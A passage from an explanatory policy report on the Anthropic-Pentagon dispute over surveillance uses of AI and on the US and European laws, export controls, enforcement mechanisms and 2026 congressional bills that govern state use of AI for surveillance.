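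The later figures matter less for judging Anthropic's motives. When Amodei refused on 26 February, he had heard Hegseth's threats but could not know that a judge would block the ban a month later. He therefore risked much more than the company later lost, which is good evidence that he meant what he said about surveillance and autonomous weapons. He may also have expected good publicity or a victory in court. The dispute was not about extinction, so none of this shows what he believed about it.

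Whether safety warnings cost Anthropic money depends partly on which judge was right about the cause. If Lin was right, the company lost business because it spoke publicly about the dangers of AI, but if Katsas was right, it lost business only because of its refusal.

The dispute is also evidence against the claim that a developer's cautious reputation makes the armed forces more willing to adopt its AI, at least under Hegseth, who preferred suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Caution had not been an obstacle earlier, when the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for secret work and praised Claude while similar limits were in force. The refusal did not necessarily protect anyone from surveillance, because the Pentagon had another supplier within hours and Anthropic's limit could reduce surveillance only if the other developers insisted on it too.

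## What rules govern the use of AI for surveillance by armed forces and the state?

The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" leaves the law as the main limit on what it may do with AI. That law restricts how agencies obtain information much more than how they use information they already have.

### The Fourth Amendment and bought data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for expecting evidence of a crime. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has treated government intrusion on a reasonable expectation of privacy as a search. In the 1970s it ruled that people have no such expectation in records they hand to a bank or a telephone company.

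The Court limited that exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained, without a warrant, 12,898 records of where Timothy Carpenter's phone had been over 127 days. The Court held, five to four, that getting seven days or more of such records was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for it. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the records reveal almost everything about a person's movements, and that nobody really volunteers them because modern life requires a phone. He called the decision narrow and said it did not consider techniques involving foreign affairs or national security.

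*Carpenter* was about records that the government forced phone companies to hand over. Many agencies instead buy location data from brokers, who collect it from ordinary apps. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant to buy this data. It said its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search location data from phones in the United States.

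The agency argues that the government may buy what any other customer can buy. Critics answer that the records reveal just as much about a person whether the government demands them or pays for them. Roberts's reasoning supports the critics, but his decision did not deal with purchases. A federal law, the Stored Communications Act, generally stops phone companies from volunteering a customer's records to the government, but it does not restrict a broker who got the same person's location from a weather app.

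### Section 702 after its repeal

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allowed intelligence agencies to collect from American companies the communications of foreigners abroad. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the procedures for up to a year at a time, so agencies didn't need a separate order for each target. Congress last renewed the section for a substantial period in April 2024, and it expired on 12 June 2026.

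Collection under Section 702 has continued despite the lapse, because the law keeps existing court authorisations in force until they expire and the surveillance court had approved another year in March. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that they will last until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He wanted a quick renewal because companies might start refusing to comply. The Congressional Research Service notes that the surveillance court can still hold a company in contempt for refusing.

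If Congress does nothing by March, agencies will generally need an individual order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. Getting that many orders in a year would require about 958 applications a day, so the programme couldn't continue near its present size.

When Americans communicate with a target, their messages enter the database. The FBI may then search it for a particular American without a warrant. It ran 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The government described the 34 per cent rise from 2024 to 2025 as a slight increase. Goitein (2026), testifying to Congress for the Brennan Center in January, said the FBI does not track all its searches, so the real number may be much higher. She also objected that the 2024 renewal greatly widened the range of companies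 that the government can compel to help. That range could plausibly include AI developers, since they store what their users type.

Defenders of these searches say the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds. CSIS's *Section 702* compares the searches to the FBI looking at a suspect's tax returns, which the government already has, and notes that the surveillance court has declined four times to treat a search as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law adds that the amendment doesn't always require a warrant for foreign intelligence. Himes's *One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* points out that the programme captures an American's information only if a foreign target is communicating with or about that person.

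Other judges disagree. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* recounts that a federal appeals court held in 2019 that a search of the database is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. A judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI had violated the amendment by searching for one US resident's messages without a warrant. The tax comparison is also weaker than it looks, because people know they are sending their returns to the government.

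AI makes it harder to say what counts as a search. The statute defines a search, or query, as the use of one or more terms to retrieve communications. An analyst could ask a model to summarise a foreign target's correspondence and describe everyone in it, without typing an American's name. The surveillance court considered a similar problem in March. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* relays reports that FBI software let analysts filter results down to one American's messages without the approvals and records that the law requires for a search. The court reportedly decided that this filtering was a search and ordered the FBI to rebuild the filters. If it applied the same reasoning to a model's summary, analysts would need approval for that too. But the government was appealing the ruling and had not published it by late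 October, more than a month after the legal deadline.

### Presidential orders and Pentagon rules

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and President George W. Bush revised in 2008, sets the general rules for American intelligence agencies. It governs most collection abroad that FISA does not cover, and no court approves that collection in advance. Agencies may collect information about US persons (mainly citizens, permanent residents and American companies) only under procedures approved by the attorney general. They must use the least intrusive technique feasible when they collect information within the United States or target US persons abroad.

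The order could become more important if section 702 is not renewed. In June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to prepare another executive order, if necessary, to replace the lost authority. A president can't cancel FISA's requirements by order, so the replacement would have a stronger legal basis for collection abroad than for wiretaps on American networks.

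The Pentagon's intelligence units follow Defense Department Manual 5240.01, issued in 2016. A unit may collect information about a US person if the information fits one of the manual's categories and the unit reasonably believes it needs the information for an authorised mission. One category is publicly available information, which the manual defines to include anything the public can buy. If a collection would bring in a lot of sensitive information about US persons, a senior official must decide whether to allow it and whether to add safeguards. Units may not collect information solely to monitor people exercising constitutional rights.

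The manual generally gives a unit up to five years to decide whether it needs to keep information it intentionally collected about US persons. This limit does little to restrain a model that can go through all the information in the first week, though it does restrain human analysts, who may never get round to most of it.

The framework accompanying President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI told agencies not to use AI to profile or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, and required extra checks for high-impact uses. The word "solely" weakens this ban, because an agency can usually give a second reason. The memorandum's standing has been doubtful since January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it. He told officials to review everything done under that order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted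 with his own policy. Even before then, the memorandum gave people under surveillance no right to sue.

Directive 3000.09, which often comes up in arguments about military AI, covers weapons, not surveillance. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a drone that only films a crowd. It probably also does not cover a model that reads intercepted messages and suggests whom to attack, if the model is separate from the weapon and a person makes the decision.

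### Europe's limits and exemptions

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using AI to identify people remotely and in real time in public places by their faces or other biometric features. It allows exceptions for finding victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in certain serious crimes. In these cases, national law must still permit the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

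Article 5 also bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the web or security cameras, and using a personality profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. But the rule on live identification does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

The Act mostly does not cover armed forces and intelligence services, because Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. A system that is also used for other purposes loses the exemption, so the Act would cover a face-recognition system that an army lends to the police to investigate ordinary crime. Outsiders may find it hard to tell when this has happened, because security services rarely describe their systems.

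The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence and doesn't require countries to apply the convention when they protect national security, though they must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and it binds only countries that ratify it.

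Governments defend these exemptions by arguing that national security is their responsibility, not the European Union's, and that publishing rules for intelligence tools would help their enemies avoid them. Exempt agencies are still bound by other laws, including the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life even against intelligence services. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* that bulk interception of communications requires independent approval at the outset and supervision throughout. Because the case concerned interception, there is some doubt about how the ruling applies to data an agency buys. British law is clearer about such data. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, the intelligence services generally need a warrant approved by an independent judicial commissioner to keep and examine a large dataset about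 mostly innocent people.

### Export controls and models on the internet

Governments also restrict the sale of surveillance technology abroad. Forty-two countries, not including China, coordinate their lists of military and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996. The lists include equipment that intercepts mobile phone communications, systems that monitor internet traffic on a large scale, and tools for delivering spyware. The arrangement is voluntary, and each country grants or refuses export licences under its own law.

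The European Union goes further by allowing controls on cyber-surveillance products that are not on any list. Under Article 5 of its 2021 dual-use regulation, an exporter needs a licence for such a product if the authorities tell it that a buyer may use the product for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks reveal such a use, the exporter must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. This is called a catch-all because officials don't have to foresee each product.

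A general AI model fits badly into these rules for three reasons. First, the European regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as products "specially designed" for covert surveillance, while developers design language models to do almost anything with text. Second, the model need not leave the country, because a foreign agency can send records to a server in California and get back a list of names. In opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the US Commerce Department said that letting foreigners use software on a company's servers is generally not an export of that software. European law counts making software available electronically as an export, but it is less clear that this includes using a model without downloading it. Third, an official can ask what a shipment of interception equipment is for, but a customer who rents a model for translation may start using it to monitor dissidents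 a month later.

Rules on chips can cover remote use. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. The rule is meant to limit China's computing power. It would not stop a police force from sending a few thousand profiles to an ordinary chatbot, because that takes very little computation.

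Controls on using AI models for surveillance would have to depend on who the customer is and how they use the model. A developer could check the identity of its foreign government customers and report suspicious requests, but it would have to monitor their prompts. If the rule extended to foreign hospitals or newspapers, they would have good reason to resent that monitoring.

### One city's location data

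Suppose an agency buys the location records of 500,000 phones in a city. At the rate in *Carpenter*, that is about 50 million records a day. A phone's position overnight usually reveals where its owner lives, so removing names gives little protection. The agency then has a model write a profile of each resident, including workplace, friends, place of worship and visits to doctors. If an analyst took an hour over each profile, the job would take 250 years of full-time work. If the model did it for 10 cents a profile, it would cost $50,000. (The hour and the 10 cents are invented.)

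The table shows what the law requires at each step and for a few variations.

| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Police demand the records from a phone company | Warrant, under *Carpenter* | Prior approval by a court or independent body |
| Police buy the records from a broker | No warrant, in the agencies' view | Data protection law applies to both broker and police |
| An intelligence service buys them | Internal procedures, no warrant | Depends on national law |
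| A model profiles every resident | No general ban or warrant requirement | Police may not predict crimes from profiles alone; exclusively national security uses are exempt |
| Police match the profiles to faces on live cameras | No federal ban | Banned, with the exceptions above |
| Police search a resident's home | Warrant, with few exceptions | Depends on national law |
| A company sells specialised profiling software abroad | Licence if it is on the control list | Licence if it is on the list or the catch-all applies |
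| A foreign agency uses a general model online | Usually no licence | Probably no licence |

The Wassenaar export control list includes police software that tracks people's movements, but only if it can search data obtained from a communications provider through a standard connection for handing data to police. Data bought from a broker doesn't come through such a connection, so software built to analyse it might not need an export licence in the United States. In Europe, the catch-all rule for unlisted items could still apply.

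Europe's biometric rules also do not cover most of the example. A system that guesses someone's religion from their face would break Article 5, but one that infers it from their visits to a mosque would not break the same rule, because location records are not normally biometric data. Police would still have to comply with data protection law, which lets them use such sensitive information only when strictly necessary. That would be very hard to show for half a million people.

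In the United States, data brokers face more restrictions when selling to some foreign buyers than when selling to the Pentagon. A 2024 law forbids them from selling Americans' precise location data to companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A Federal Trade Commission settlement also restricts how the broker Gravy Analytics sells data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches, but it makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

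So an American agency can buy the data and profile the city, the two steps that matter most, before it needs a warrant. If it then seeks a warrant to search a resident's home, the application will be about that one person, and the judge may never learn that the agency profiled everyone else.

### Who can enforce a limit?

A supplier's contract can forbid surveillance that the law allows. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon did, but the company couldn't check compliance, and the Pentagon soon found another supplier. Residents of the city in the example couldn't enforce such a contract and probably wouldn't know it existed. A developer can also train its model to refuse to profile people, which works even if nobody monitors the agency, but the agency could switch to a free model it can modify. Contracts therefore protect people only while agencies need a particular supplier more than they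 want the forbidden use.

Courts can order an agency to stop, and the agency can't escape the order by changing suppliers, but somebody has to bring a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. A resident profiled in secret would have the same difficulty. Criminal defendants may learn more, but they can gain little even when they win. The Brooklyn judge who found that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment still let prosecutors keep their evidence. The surveillance court also authorised another year of collection in the same ruling that faulted the filters.

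Inspectors don't need a victim to come forward, and they can read secret files. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had followed the rules in 98.6 per cent of its searches for Americans in the year to April 2025. At that rate, a model that profiled 500,000 people would produce 7,000 improper profiles. A compliance rate can also miss activity that nobody records as a search, as reportedly happened with the filters. The inspector general, who could recommend changes but not order them, also found that the FBI's auditing office was short of staff, and he would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past".

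The defence act for 2026, which AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* records as signed on 18 December 2025, requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* reports that section 6602 also requires them to evaluate its lawfulness, fairness and accountability. These evaluations could produce useful records, but an agency that believes it may buy location data without a warrant would presumably judge a model that analyses the data to be lawful.

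Only a legislature can close that gap completely. It can forbid a purchase that courts might allow, refuse to fund a system, or make a power expire unless the government justifies it again. Expiry can be slow to take effect. Collection under section 702 will have continued for nine months after the section's repeal. A power can also expire for unrelated reasons. House Democrats had refused to extend section 702 while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was acting director of national intelligence.

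### The bills before Congress in 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March, a few weeks after the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) lists three uses of AI that the bill would prohibit for the Defense Department: launching nuclear weapons, domestic mass surveillance, and killing with autonomous weapons without human involvement. According to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, the bill would restrict AI monitoring of people in the United States without a legal basis specific to the individual. This would probably stop the Pentagon from profiling a whole city, because it would have no such basis for most residents. The FBI and the immigration authorities could still do so, because the bill covers only the Defense Department.

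The bill has not advanced on its own. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reported that in June Slotkin expected its text to become part of the annual defence bill. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also introduced a bill that month, *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on the department's "secure and accountable use" of AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee instead mostly followed a proposal by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* found its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. In a summary reproduced by Capitol Releases, Gillibrand says the committee's bill "bans" AI for nuclear launches but only "limits" it for domestic surveillance.

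An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in June would stop the Pentagon from spending money on AI for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant under the Fourth Amendment. Agencies already say that buying location data requires no warrant, so on their view the amendment wouldn't affect those purchases. González, a critic quoted in the University of Georgia's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, called it misleading to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" military use of AI. The defence bill that the House passed in July, by 219 votes to 206, would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

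Other bills concern data, whatever tool an agency uses to analyse it. S. 3893 would require a warrant to search section 702 data for information about Americans and would narrow the range of companies that must assist, while H.R. 8035 would renew the section unchanged. In April the House voted 235 to 191 for a renewal until 2029 with more internal review and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. In June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up.

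The Surveillance Accountability Act, by the Republican Thomas Massie, comes closest to covering the purchase in the example. According to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*, it would require probable cause before federal law enforcement can access Americans' private digital data. It would not obviously bind military intelligence, and it has been in committee since April. The same newsletter reports that more than two dozen groups asked congressional leaders in November for a warrant requirement and a ban on buying Americans' data from brokers. They argued that AI had made it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyse such data at scale.

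In late November, negotiators from the two chambers were still working on the final defence bill. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters of section 702 wanted to use the bill to renew it before Democrats took control of Congress. The Republican senator Mike Rounds had described this plan, but Democrats who favoured renewal had not said whether they would support it, according to Banner and Backbone. Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, told Republicans to accept a renewal now because the next Congress would write a "very different" one. Reformers want to wait for the same reason. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also plan hearings on federal agencies' AI surveillance tools, which could reveal how many agencies already combine bought data with models.
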